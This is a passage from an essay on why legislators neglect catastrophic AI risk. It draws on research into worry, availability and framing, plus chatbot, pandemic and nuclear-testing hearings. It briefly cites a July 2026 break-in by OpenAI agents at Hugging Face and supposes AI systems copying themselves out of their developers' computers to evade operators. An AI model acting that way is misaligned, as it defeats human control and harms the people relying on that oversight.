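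An important weakness of the survey is that nobody can know what would have happened without the pandemic. Between the two rounds there were large climate protests, wildfires in Australia and a new British law on carbon emissions, which might have raised concern about as much as Covid-19 lowered it. Evensen and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because only about 3% of the sample or their families had joined each of the main protest movements. The researchers also asked how serious people thought climate change was, which is not quite the same as how much it worried them.

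Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, measured attention and worry separately in the United States, Italy and China. They found that as attention to Covid-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change decreased but worry about climate change did not. In an earlier poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), they reported collecting about 15,000 survey responses in six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, another 5,000 from a representative American sample, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles.

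The statistical supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* shows that some of the effects were small. A thousandfold increase in daily Covid-19 cases was associated with a fall of at most about 0.1 points in how much people said they thought about climate change. Worry about climate change rose very slightly, and thinking about the economy rose by about 0.4 points. Tweets and news articles showed the same pattern, with less on climate change and terrorism and more on the economy and unemployment. Covid-19 increased attention to the economy because people saw a connection between the two, as happened with the recession and a competing issue in Zhu's data.

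In the American sample, each additional point of worry about Covid-19 was associated with about half a point more worry about climate change, after adjusting for party, ideology, age and other characteristics. Some people may worry more about everything, which would produce this result even if each person had a limited capacity for worry. But Sisco and colleagues also followed individuals over time and found that people who became more worried about Covid-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too. In all three countries, people who worried more about Covid-19 also showed more support for climate policies.

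There is some evidence on the other side. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analysed nearly 24 million tweets about climate change from 2018 to 2022. It found fewer expressions of fear and anxiety during surges of Covid-19, after accounting for hurricanes, wildfires, media coverage and the 2020 election. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. However, people choose what to express in tweets, and the most anxious people may have been tweeting about the virus instead. The surveys are better evidence about worry because people reported it directly, though surveys could miss short-lived changes.

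War is a harsher test of the "finite pool of worry" idea than a pandemic. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from September and October 2023, more than a year and a half into the full-scale Russian invasion. About 56% of those who said the war had completely changed their lives were highly worried about experiencing extreme weather linked to climate change in the next three years, compared with 44% of those who reported a relatively low impact. The gap remained after adjusting for age, sex and region. A single survey can't show that the war caused the extra worry, and people who give high ratings on one question may do the same on the next. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. Still, the Ukrainian result is hard to reconcile with a small,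 fixed pool of worry that a war would have used up.

The argument that one danger crowds out another assumes both that dangers compete for attention and that they compete for worry. These tests support the first premise fairly well, except for issues that people see as connected, but support for the second is much weaker. None of the Covid-19 or Ukrainian studies was about AI or asked legislators how they divide their time, though other researchers have since run experiments with messages about AI risk.

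If legislators are like the people in these surveys, a committee could turn from extinction to jobs while its members stayed as worried about extinction as before. Blumenthal, who seems to have taken the larger danger seriously, may be an example. Frightening such a member further would probably achieve little. It would make more sense to ask for a separate hearing, or to send a written question, which wouldn't take up any of the member's five minutes for questions.

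## Availability: why remembered harms come first, and the record of pandemic warnings

Availability means judging how likely or frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most legislators can recall a constituent who lost money to a scam, but none can recall an AI catastrophe. If they judge the two dangers by the examples they remember, fraud will seem more pressing, and a committee short of time may leave out catastrophic AI risk partly for that reason.

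People who judge AI risks by the harms they remember would be right that fraud is more common, but they can't use memory to tell whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in ten or one in a million.

### Judging by what comes to mind

The idea comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Availability* (1973). In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people asked whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. A separate group, asked to write down the names, remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others.

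In another experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. It is easier to think of words by their first letter than by their third. Paying people for accuracy made no difference in a version of this experiment.

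Tversky and Kahneman considered ease of recall a fair guide to frequency, because common things are usually easier to remember. It misleads when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes an example memorable.

People can count examples of names and letters but not of human extinction, so they might judge its likelihood by how easily they can imagine it. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of estimating a politician's chance of losing an election by thinking of ways the politician could lose support. Availability can therefore involve remembering cases or imagining scenarios. No one remembers an AI catastrophe, but some people can imagine one much more easily than others.

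### What people think kills

The best-known evidence about real dangers comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). The researchers made 106 pairs from 41 causes of death in the United States and asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year. They considered the League members among the best-informed people in town.

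Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. Although people usually chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, most students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which in fact killed about 20 times as many. In a later experiment, the researchers described these biases and asked people to avoid them, but the errors remained.

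Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that people overestimate the number of dramatic deaths and underestimate the number of less dramatic ones. They suggested that the news was partly responsible, because newspapers reported far more homicides than suicides even though suicides were more common. The finding became a standard example of availability, and it implies that legislators would worry most about whichever AI harms get the most coverage.

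Much of that conclusion has not held up. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, compared the original data with data from similar studies in Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries, the media covered dramatic deaths more than their frequency warranted, but only the original American participants overestimated dramatic deaths relative to undramatic ones. Across the three studies, the data were about seven times as likely if people did not have this bias as if they did. The samples were small (74, 45 and 85 people), and comparing the ranks of causes could miss subtler errors. Still, Pachur found no such bias in most other studies that asked for similar estimates without measuring media coverage.

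The number of deaths people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did. This is still availability, but people seem to give less weight to examples they know only from the media.

Legislators are unusually likely to meet people who have been harmed, because such people write to them, visit their offices and appear at hearings. If Pachur's result applies to legislators, meeting one bereaved parent could affect a member's judgement more than reading a hundred articles. But none of the three studies surveyed legislators, and they were about how often people die of known causes, not about new technologies.

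### The number of examples or the ease of finding them

People in the experiment with famous names may have relied on how many famous names they remembered, or on how easily the names came to mind. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, tried to separate these explanations with a test in which they would lead to opposite judgments.

Researchers asked 40 students at a German university to describe six or 12 occasions when they had behaved either assertively or unassertively. Most people can easily think of eight or nine occasions but struggle to get past ten. Students who described 12 assertive acts had more evidence of being assertive than those who described six, but had found it harder to produce.

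On a ten-point scale, students who described six assertive acts rated their assertiveness at 6.3 on average, and those who described 12 rated it at 5.2. For unassertive acts, the pattern reversed, and the average rating was 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after 12. The students seemed to reason that if examples were so hard to find, the behavior couldn't be typical of them. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a second experiment with 158 students found the same pattern, and that result was significant.

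Many later papers reported similar effects. Then Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer ran four studies, including a repeat of the original experiment with 661 people. In three of the four, people found it harder to produce more examples, as expected, but this had no detectable effect on how assertive or confident they rated themselves. An earlier replication attempt with 1,323 people had also failed, according to *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a Replication Index blog post that reanalysed the research.

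The Replication Index post disputes a review by Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), which found a moderate effect even after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. When Replication Index gave larger studies more weight, the average effect was close to zero. It also collected 128 published tests, of which 83% were statistically significant. From the spread of the results, it estimated that only about 8% would have been significant if researchers had published every test they ran.

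That is strong evidence against a general effect, but there may be exceptions. The post identifies a few sets of studies with better evidence, including studies of how expensive a shop is and how much a trip to England is worth. It suggests that people may rely more on ease of recall when they don't already have a settled opinion. People know a lot about how assertive they are, but many legislators probably know little about whether an AI system could escape human control. Ease of recall might therefore matter for AI even though the effect fails in the original experiment.

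A witness's vivid account of an AI takeover might make one seem more likely to legislators if they respond to how easily they can picture a danger. The account would add nothing if they respond to the cases they know of, because it describes something that hasn't happened.

### How a memory spreads

So far the evidence concerns one person judging alone. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how many people's judgements can reinforce one another, a process it calls an availability cascade.

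An availability cascade usually begins with a striking event. A few people say publicly that the event shows a serious danger. Others who know little about the subject assume these people have good reasons, and come to believe it too. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade. Some people who have doubts keep quiet or join in because they want approval, which makes it a reputational cascade as well. Each new statement reminds everyone of the danger, so it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, which persuades more people to speak.

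Small differences in who is willing to speak can decide how far a cascade goes. In a hypothetical committee of ten, one member will speak about a danger without any support, another will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on. If the first member speaks, all ten eventually do. But if the second member is a little more cautious and waits for two colleagues, the first member speaks and nobody follows. The first committee would seem unanimous and the second almost indifferent, though their members hold almost identical views.

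Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start cascades, for good or selfish reasons. Environmental groups publicised the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State to support stricter rules, and companies publicised huge damages awards to support limits on lawsuits. Such campaigns can draw attention to a problem that people have long ignored, or produce wasteful laws against a small one. The term fits both people who campaign on AI and child safety and people who campaign on the risk of extinction from AI.

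Kuran and Sunstein wrote mainly about alarm over minor risks, but their theory can also help explain a lack of alarm over a large one, since a danger without a striking event is unlikely to start a cascade. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that pushes a problem onto the agenda. An incident short of catastrophe might do this for catastrophic risk, as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face arguably did. Concern for reputation could also discourage warnings, because a senator who raised extinction in front of grieving parents might seem callous, whatever the other senators privately thought.

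### One victim and many

Hearings often feature a person who has suffered the harm under discussion. People sometimes explain the power of this testimony by the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more help to one named person than to a larger number of anonymous people. This effect changes how much people want to do about a harm, and it is easy to confuse with availability, which changes how common they think the harm is. Suppose a senator meets a mother whose son died after talking to a chatbot, and then raises an estimate of how many such deaths there are. That is availability. If the estimate stays the same but the senator wants to spend ten times as much on preventing these deaths, that is closer to the identifiable-victim effect.

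The identifiable victim effect is weaker than its reputation suggests. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 studies, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of 0.05 between the presence of an identifiable victim and people's willingness to help, which accounts for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in willingness to help. Maximilian Maier and colleagues later reanalysed these studies and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. In 2023 they reported that they had repeated a well-known experiment on charitable giving with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

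The donations in the replication were hypothetical, and reading a paragraph about a child is very different from sitting opposite a parent. The experiments therefore can't rule out a strong effect in a hearing room, but they give little support for assuming one. A named victim in a hearing also usually comes with other things that could matter just as much, such as a company to blame and a proposed law.

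### The chatbot hearing of September 2025

On 16 September 2025, a Senate subcommittee heard from three parents. Matthew Raine's son Adam and Megan Garcia's son Sewell had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. The third parent, a mother who testified as Jane Doe, had a son who survived but was living in a residential treatment centre. A psychologist and a researcher from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also testified. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

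Senator Dick Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, gave an explanation of persuasion that resembles the availability heuristic. He recalled that when families had told the committee about their tragedies on an earlier occasion, "what was an issue far away came close to home". He credited such testimony with uniting senators who agreed on little else. The parents also encouraged the senators to generalise from their cases. Garcia said that her son's death was not rare or isolated, and that the same thing was happening to children in every state.

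The senators also used statistics. Robbie Torney, the Common Sense Media witness, said that three in four teenagers had used AI companions and that only 37% of parents knew their children were using AI. Durbin began his questions by asking for those figures again. He then asked each parent what the first warning signs had been. They described sons who stayed in their rooms, gave up fishing and hiking, or avoided a father they used to talk to most evenings, and nobody could give a similar first-hand account of extinction.

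Senator Josh Hawley had called the hearing to examine chatbots, so its focus on children was not displacement. But one exchange shows how a familiar harm can move ahead of a broader AI problem. Senator Richard Blumenthal mentioned the "comprehensive framework" he and Hawley had developed because AI carried "a whole range of dangers and risks". He thought the framework might cover chatbots, but said that what the parents described "demands action on its own as a separate issue". He may have said this simply because a narrow bill is easier to pass. He also had one ready to amend, the Kids Online Safety Act.

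Raine also testified that on the day Adam died, Sam Altman said companies should release AI systems and learn from the results "while the stakes are relatively low". Raine asked, "low stakes for who?" Altman was probably comparing current systems with more powerful ones to come, but to a parent who has lost a child, an argument that ranks present harms below future ones can sound like indifference. A senator who makes that argument risks sounding indifferent too.

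Two days after the parents testified, Senator Josh Hawley demanded documents about chatbot policies from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, and cited the parents in the letters, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Blumenthal told the hearing that the Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to three, but that technology companies had blocked it in the House. The psychologist, Mitch Prinstein, had testified about social media in 2023 and said that little federal action had followed. Vivid testimony seems to have secured these families a hearing and an investigation, but it has not been enough to secure a law. Witnesses on catastrophic risk should not assume that a more memorable warning would be enough either.

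### Pandemic warnings before 2020

Pandemics are a better test of availability than chatbots, because experts warned of a rare disaster for years before it happened. If availability governs what legislators do, they will spend heavily during an outbreak, lose interest between outbreaks and prepare for the kind of disease they remember.

Some of the record fits this pattern. Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, and in December 2014, after a few cases reached the United States, Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency funding, partly to help other countries detect and contain future outbreaks. In February 2016, when the Zika virus was spreading through the Americas and causing severe birth defects, President Obama asked Congress for about $1.9 billion. Congress had not approved the money by April, so the administration moved $589 million to Zika from other programmes,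 including $510 million left over from Ebola. Congress approved $1.1 billion in late September.

Money for preparing against unseen outbreaks went to fighting a visible one. But limited funding explains this at least as well as memory does. The administration moved the Ebola funds because Congress had not provided new money, and officials who worried equally about both diseases might have done the same.

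The stockpile of protective masks followed a similar course. The US government distributed about 85 million high-filtration masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not fully replaced them when Covid-19 arrived. That fits a pattern of fading interest, but tight budgets after the financial crisis may also have contributed.

Other parts of the record fit the availability explanation less well. In November 2005, President George W. Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic, and Congress approved $3.8 billion the next month. The bird flu that worried officials had killed fewer than 100 people worldwide and nobody in the United States, so legislators were willing to spend billions on a catastrophe that had not happened. But they did have earlier disasters to remember. Flu had killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and Hurricane Katrina had just shown how badly a government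 could handle a disaster it had been warned about.

Committees also kept holding hearings on the subject. In June 2018, a House subcommittee held one on the country's readiness for biological attacks, pandemics and new infectious diseases. On 4 December 2019, within days of the first known Covid-19 cases in China, the same subcommittee held another on flu season and public health preparedness. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease scientist, testified at both. Members can hardly have left pandemics out of these hearings, but they may still have spent more time on the ordinary flu season than on a severe pandemic. Only a count of their questions, like the one described earlier for AI hearings, would show how they divided their attention.

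A warning was less likely to stand out when it shared a hearing with other threats. On 29 January 2019, Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, warned the Senate Intelligence Committee in a written threat assessment that the world remained vulnerable to a flu pandemic or other large outbreak that could cause "massive rates of death and disability". The assessment also covered Russia, China, terrorism, cyberattacks and much else. News reports concentrated on Iran and North Korea, where Coats and other intelligence chiefs had contradicted President Trump. Those disputes were new and political, which gave the press reasons to prefer them that had little to do with how easily people could remember a pandemic.

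Britain's experience supports availability most clearly. Pandemic flu had been near the top of the government's list of national risks for more than a decade. In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials had planned for flu and paid too little attention to other diseases, and their main strategy dated from 2011. Flu had caused every pandemic in recent British memory, while the SARS coronavirus of 2003 had barely reached the country. South Korea, where the related MERS virus killed 38 people in 2015, was much quicker than Britain to test for Covid-19 on a large scale.

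On this evidence, remembered disasters affect which catastrophe governments prepare for, but don't stop them from preparing. That is discouraging for efforts to prepare for an AI catastrophe. A pandemic planner can point to 1918, and even preparing for the wrong virus leaves some useful hospitals and laboratories. A legislature that prepared for the AI harms it remembers would have rules about deepfakes and chatbots, which might do little against a system that had escaped human control.

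Voters may also discourage preparation. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county votes in US presidential elections with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Even a politician who fully understood the danger would therefore have more to gain by waiting. This could happen without politicians forgetting past disasters, although voters' memories may partly explain why they reward relief. The evidence also comes from disasters such as floods and storms, after which there is another election. There would be no election after human extinction, so politicians who took that possibility seriously would have less incentive to wait.

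### Extinction is easy to picture

Availability alone doesn't predict that legislators will neglect extinction. Anyone who has seen *The Terminator* (1984) or *The Matrix* (1999) can picture machines turning on humanity, probably more easily than a biased hiring algorithm. If people judge a danger by how easily they can imagine it, they should think an AI takeover quite likely, and committees should want to talk about it.

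Lichtenstein and colleagues listed films and books, along with newspapers and television, among the indirect experiences that could distort people's estimates. In Pachur's Swiss study, people counted the deaths they could recall from the media, including films and novels. These counts did not predict their estimates once deaths in their own circle were taken into account. The findings suggest a way to defend the availability theory, since people may know that a film is not evidence and discount it. Familiar plots might even make a real warning sound like fiction, though that is only a guess.

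If people ignore what they have only seen on a screen, as this defence claims, then vivid images can't explain why deepfakes and chatbots get so much attention, and the explanation has to be that legislators know of real cases. The defence also makes the theory too flexible unless someone decides beforehand which examples count. Otherwise, a supporter can count a film about extinction as an example when legislators discuss the risk and dismiss it when they don't.

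In his 2016 article "The Tragedy of the Uncommons", Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, gave three reasons why societies neglect very rare catastrophes. The first is availability, since people have no experience of such events to remember. People also become numb to very large numbers, so a billion deaths may not feel much worse than a million. Finally, the threat of punishment or lawsuits does little to deter anyone if the catastrophe destroys the courts or leaves nobody to sue.

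Films might partly make up for the lack of experience, but they don't restore the threat of a lawsuit and probably do little to reduce numbness. Wiener's argument can therefore explain why a danger that everyone can picture still gets little protection. But it explains laws and spending better than it explains a conversation in a hearing. A senator can ask a witness how likely extinction is even if no court could hear a lawsuit afterward. Numbness doesn't fully explain a change of subject either, since a senator who feels nothing about a billion deaths could still ask out of curiosity or duty.

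Wiener's reasons also lead to different advice for witnesses. If the problem is a lack of remembered cases, a documented incident in which an AI system evaded its operators should prompt more questions about loss of control than a fictional account of the same event. If the problem is numbness, an incident might help because it is small enough to grasp, while raising the predicted death toll would not help. Researchers could test this by giving legislative staff the same warning with a real incident, an invented story or a larger death toll, and comparing the questions they draft. If the invented story prompted as many questions about loss of control as the real incident, the case for remembered examples would be much weaker.

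## Framing: restating a catastrophe as a familiar problem, and the record of nuclear testimony

A witness who knows that legislators respond to harms they have seen can try to present a catastrophic risk as one of those harms. Campaigners against nuclear weapons did this in the 1950s with radioactive strontium from fallout, which Americans could object to finding in their children's milk even though few of them could do anything about a nuclear war. Their objections helped produce a 1963 treaty that stopped most of the fallout but required no country to dismantle its weapons.

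### What a frame does

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as choosing "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient, or easier to notice. In this account, a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a treatment. Calling a cloned voice on the telephone "fraud" identifies a criminal and a victim, and makes the problem a matter for the police. Calling it a failure of bank security instead puts the bank at fault and makes better checks the remedy.

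The political scientist Deborah Stone wrote about the causal part in Political Science Quarterly (1989), arguing that a misfortune becomes a political problem when people tell a story in which someone's actions caused it. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, describes Stone's four kinds of story. In an accidental story, such as one about a hurricane, nobody is to blame. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly caused the harm. In an inadvertent story, people acted on purpose but did not mean to do harm. In a mechanical story, the harm comes from machines or organisations that carry out someone else's design.

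A terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen fits the intentional story, and legislators have plenty of experience with laws against terrorists. Loss of control probably fits the inadvertent story best, since the developers meant to build the system but did not mean it to escape. But a legislator may think of superhuman AI as something that arrives without anyone causing it, which is an accidental story and leaves a committee with nobody to regulate.

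Researchers use "framing" to mean two different things. One is equivalence framing, in which the wording changes but the facts stay the same. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the cautious programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when told that 400 would die under it.

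Emphasis framing draws attention to a different part of the issue. Describing a 5% chance of extinction as a 95% chance of survival is equivalence framing, while talking about layoffs instead of extinction is emphasis framing. A new emphasis gives people different information, so they may have good reason to change their minds. Displacement and translation both change the emphasis, so the disease experiment is weak evidence about either.

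A frame also settles early which committee handles a problem, what remedy it considers, and how it measures success. Suppose an AI system copies itself out of its developer's computers and nobody can find all the copies. If members of Congress see this as a computer crime, the bill goes to a judiciary committee, the remedy is prosecution, and success means convictions. If they see a faulty product, a commerce committee might write rules for recalls and count how many faulty products remain on sale. That committee could meet its target even though a recall would do nothing about a copy running on a stranger's server. Legal liability and the race with China, both common frames in 2026, bring their own committees and targets.

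### Fallout in 1957 and nuclear war in 1959

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which controlled most policy on civilian nuclear power until the 1970s, heard testimony on both a familiar nuclear harm and a catastrophic one. In 1957, its radiation subcommittee, chaired by Representative Chet Holifield, examined fallout from weapons tests. Fallout is the radioactive material that drifts down after a nuclear explosion. In 1959, the subcommittee examined nuclear war.

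The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1957) planned eight days of hearings in May and June and sent witnesses an outline with twelve topics. The outline followed radioactive dust from a nuclear explosion through the air, soil and plants to the human body. One topic was strontium-90 and caesium-137. Strontium-90 behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows and through their milk into human bones, where its radiation can cause cancer. Witnesses were to discuss whether adding lime to soil or calcium to milk would reduce the danger.

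Holifield complained that uncoordinated information had "snowed under" the public and Congress, and said the hearings' chief purpose was to give them a "frame of reference". He meant background knowledge, but the hearings' outline was also a frame in Entman's sense. It mentioned nuclear war in a few places, mainly as another source of fallout. Holifield left proposals to stop or limit testing for later discussion. He also hoped the hearings would provide background for separate hearings on compensation for workers injured by radiation.

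This was not displacement, because Holifield announced the subject beforehand and said which questions would have to wait, so anyone who disagreed could object. The committee also held four more days of hearings on tests in May 1959 (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Fallout from nuclear weapons tests, summary-analysis of hearings*, 1959), then returned to the larger danger in June with five days on nuclear war.

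For the June hearings, Holifield asked experts to assume that an enemy had dropped 263 nuclear bombs on American cities and military bases. Time's *the atom facts of attack* reported the official estimate, in which 23 million Americans died at once and 25.9 million more suffered fatal injuries. According to the Center for Public Integrity, officials had briefed President Eisenhower in 1958 on the government's real estimate for a war with the Soviet Union, but the government kept it secret for more than half a century.

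The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959) records members using familiar things to picture nuclear war without changing the subject. Frank Shelton, the technical director of the Defense Atomic Support Agency, explained that fallout would start to land about half an hour after an explosion. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chair, said, "I am going to get under a shower." When Shelton warned about flying glass, a representative pointed out that every schoolroom in the country had "tremendous expanses of glass".

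Still, the earlier interest in fallout affected a hearing about war. Shelton told the members that the "pendulum of interest has swung to fallout" and that people tended to overlook the other effects. A ten-megaton bomb exploding at ground level could spread lethal fallout over about 1,500 square miles, but it could burn exposed skin and start fires over about 2,000. Local fallout caused none of the nearly 400,000 casualties at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Shelton worked for a defence agency and may have wanted to play down fallout, but a civil defence plan printed in the same record contained a similar complaint. According to the plan, the government spent about $20 million a year on research into peacetime fallout, while the special problems of wartime were "mostly being neglected".

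A measure chosen for a familiar harm can be a poor measure of a catastrophic one. Time reported that experts at the hearings expected the average survivor of the hypothetical war to absorb about 200 micromicrocuries of strontium-90, compared with five to ten at the time. That level was roughly the permissible maximum, so a war that killed nearly 49 million Americans would have been a borderline case if judged by strontium-90 alone.

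The two subjects also gave Congress different things to work with, as the table shows.

| | Fallout from tests | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes it | Governments that test weapons, including the American one | An enemy, or someone's mistake |
| Who suffers | People already eating and drinking contaminated food and milk | Tens of millions of people, if war comes |
| Proposed remedy | Stop testing in the open air | Shelters, deterrence or disarmament |
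| Sign of success | Less strontium-90 in milk and bones | No war, which is hard to credit to any one policy |

In Stone's terms, fallout made a much better causal story, because a government was causing it and could stop whenever it chose. The subcommittee did hear testimony about the catastrophe, but the proposed remedy failed. Experts testified that 12 million fewer people would die if every family built a basement shelter, and that a federal shelter programme costing $5 billion to $20 billion could save many more. That same week, the House Appropriations Committee refused to spend even $2.7 million to start a shelter for key government agencies.

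Besides framing, cost and effectiveness could also explain the difference. Ending tests would save money, while shelters would cost billions and might fail in a larger attack. A legislature that fully understood both dangers could still have preferred the cheaper remedy.

### Milk, teeth and the test ban

*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes the alarm over nuclear fallout in the 1950s. In 1954, American tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year. Scientists including Linus Pauling and Barry Commoner warned of leukaemia, bone cancer and genetic damage. By 1959, strontium-90 had begun to appear in American wheat and milk.

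Commoner also helped found a citizens' committee in St Louis that began collecting children's milk teeth at the end of 1958. Teeth retain strontium from when they form, so scientists could compare children born in different years. The first results, published in 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen as testing increased. Families eventually sent in about 300,000 teeth. The survey let parents help measure a worldwide hazard and gave them evidence from their own children's bodies.

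The best-known campaign group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), appealed to the same concern for children. One of its advertisements showed Benjamin Spock, author of the country's most popular book on baby care, frowning at a little girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". In late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to nuclear testing.

People worried about nuclear war as well as milk. In the same year, 64% named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. Novels and films about the end of the world drew large audiences, and SANE's first advertisement had warned of "a danger unlike any danger that has ever existed". It would therefore be wrong to conclude that people worried about milk because they couldn't face the thought of nuclear war. The campaign used the familiar harm alongside the catastrophe, so we can't tell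 from its success which of the two moved people more.

The campaign did not produce the treaty alone, either. Boyer notes that opposition to testing rose when relations with the Soviet Union improved and fell when they worsened. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. In a televised speech in July 1963, President Kennedy gave fallout as one of four reasons for the treaty. The others were lower tension, fewer countries with nuclear weapons and a limit on the arms race. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

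The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed them underground, where they would release far less radioactivity into the air. This was a victory for anyone worried about fallout in milk. France and China did not sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward, but the three countries that had done nearly all the atmospheric testing stopped. Strontium-90 in milk fell sharply over the rest of the decade.

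Testing continued. Boyer reports that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, and that some of the weapons were fifty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The increase looks larger than it otherwise would because the earlier period included most of a testing halt that lasted almost three years. But the United States kept testing until 1992, conducting about 700 tests after 1963.

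Stockpiles grew too. The Center for Public Integrity puts the American arsenal of the late 1950s at more than 7,000 warheads, with nearly 20 added each day. It had reached about 28,000 by the year of the treaty and peaked at 31,255 in 1967. The Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. Boyer quotes the physicist Bernard Feld, who called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

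The fallout frame does not fully explain the exemption for underground tests. Kennedy had wanted to ban those too, but the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Americans had asked for about seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets had offered no more than three. The frame probably made the smaller treaty easier to celebrate, because campaigners who had asked only for clean milk had got what they wanted. Those who had asked for fewer bombs still had good reason to keep campaigning.

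### How public concern faded

Few people kept going. By 1965, the share of Americans who named war the most urgent problem had dropped from 64% to 16%, and the issue soon disappeared from the list. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, attracted 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. In a 1969 poll that let people name two or three problems, 63% mentioned the Vietnam War and 2% mentioned nuclear war.

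The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton proposed that people deaden their feelings about a danger too terrible to face. Boyer finds this popular explanation suggestive but incomplete, because it can't explain why the same public was so active before 1963. His own explanation has five parts. Treaties gave an appearance of progress, and tests moved out of sight. Publicity for nuclear power made the atom seem benign. Specialists took over military strategy and taught that large arsenals would keep the peace. Finally, activists turned their energy to Vietnam and the politics of the New Left.

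The first two parts follow from the treaty. Once the visible harm had gone, nuclear weapons had little presence in daily life, and the people who had been measuring strontium in teeth had less to measure. Vietnam fits the competition between issues that Zhu later described, but it can't easily explain the whole decline, because the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was already writing about the change of mood in January 1964, more than a year before the major escalation of the war. Boyer accepts that some of the calm was reasonable, since relations between the two governments had improved and war had probably become less likely.

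SANE's records show that its activists openly chose to put Vietnam ahead of nuclear weapons. At a board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons shared ninth place on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. The board agreed that those three subjects needed attention but that Vietnam had to come first until the war ended. In 1969 the group dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

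### The nuclear-winter hearings

Nuclear war returned to the agenda in the 1980s, partly because of a predicted harm that had no present victims. In 1983 Carl Sagan and four other scientists published a paper on "nuclear winter", the idea that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and chill the planet for months. Crops could fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. Congressional committees held hearings on the idea in 1984, and Congress required the Pentagon to report on it.

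Sagan and a senior Pentagon official argued about that report before two House subcommittees in March 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*, the Pentagon accepted that a nuclear war could cause a civilisation-ending freeze but saw no need to re-examine its strategy. Sagan said the report would have earned a D, or perhaps a "C minus", as a student paper.

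These hearings are evidence against the idea that a catastrophe can get a legislature's attention only if it is presented as a familiar harm. Scientists described a disaster that had never happened, and the responsible department replied directly. But the hearings are only a partial counterexample, because the department said nothing had to change. The prediction also came during mass protests against nuclear weapons, so it had an audience that an isolated warning might have lacked.

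David Meyer, looking back on decades of antinuclear activism, argues that an issue's visibility may have nothing to do with its urgency. Activists have sometimes made nuclear weapons visible and got politicians to adopt reforms that made the world "a little less dangerous", which he calls "modest wins". The test ban would fit that description. People who had hoped for disarmament could fairly call it a disappointment, but there is no good evidence that a campaign that ignored fallout in milk would have got them any closer.

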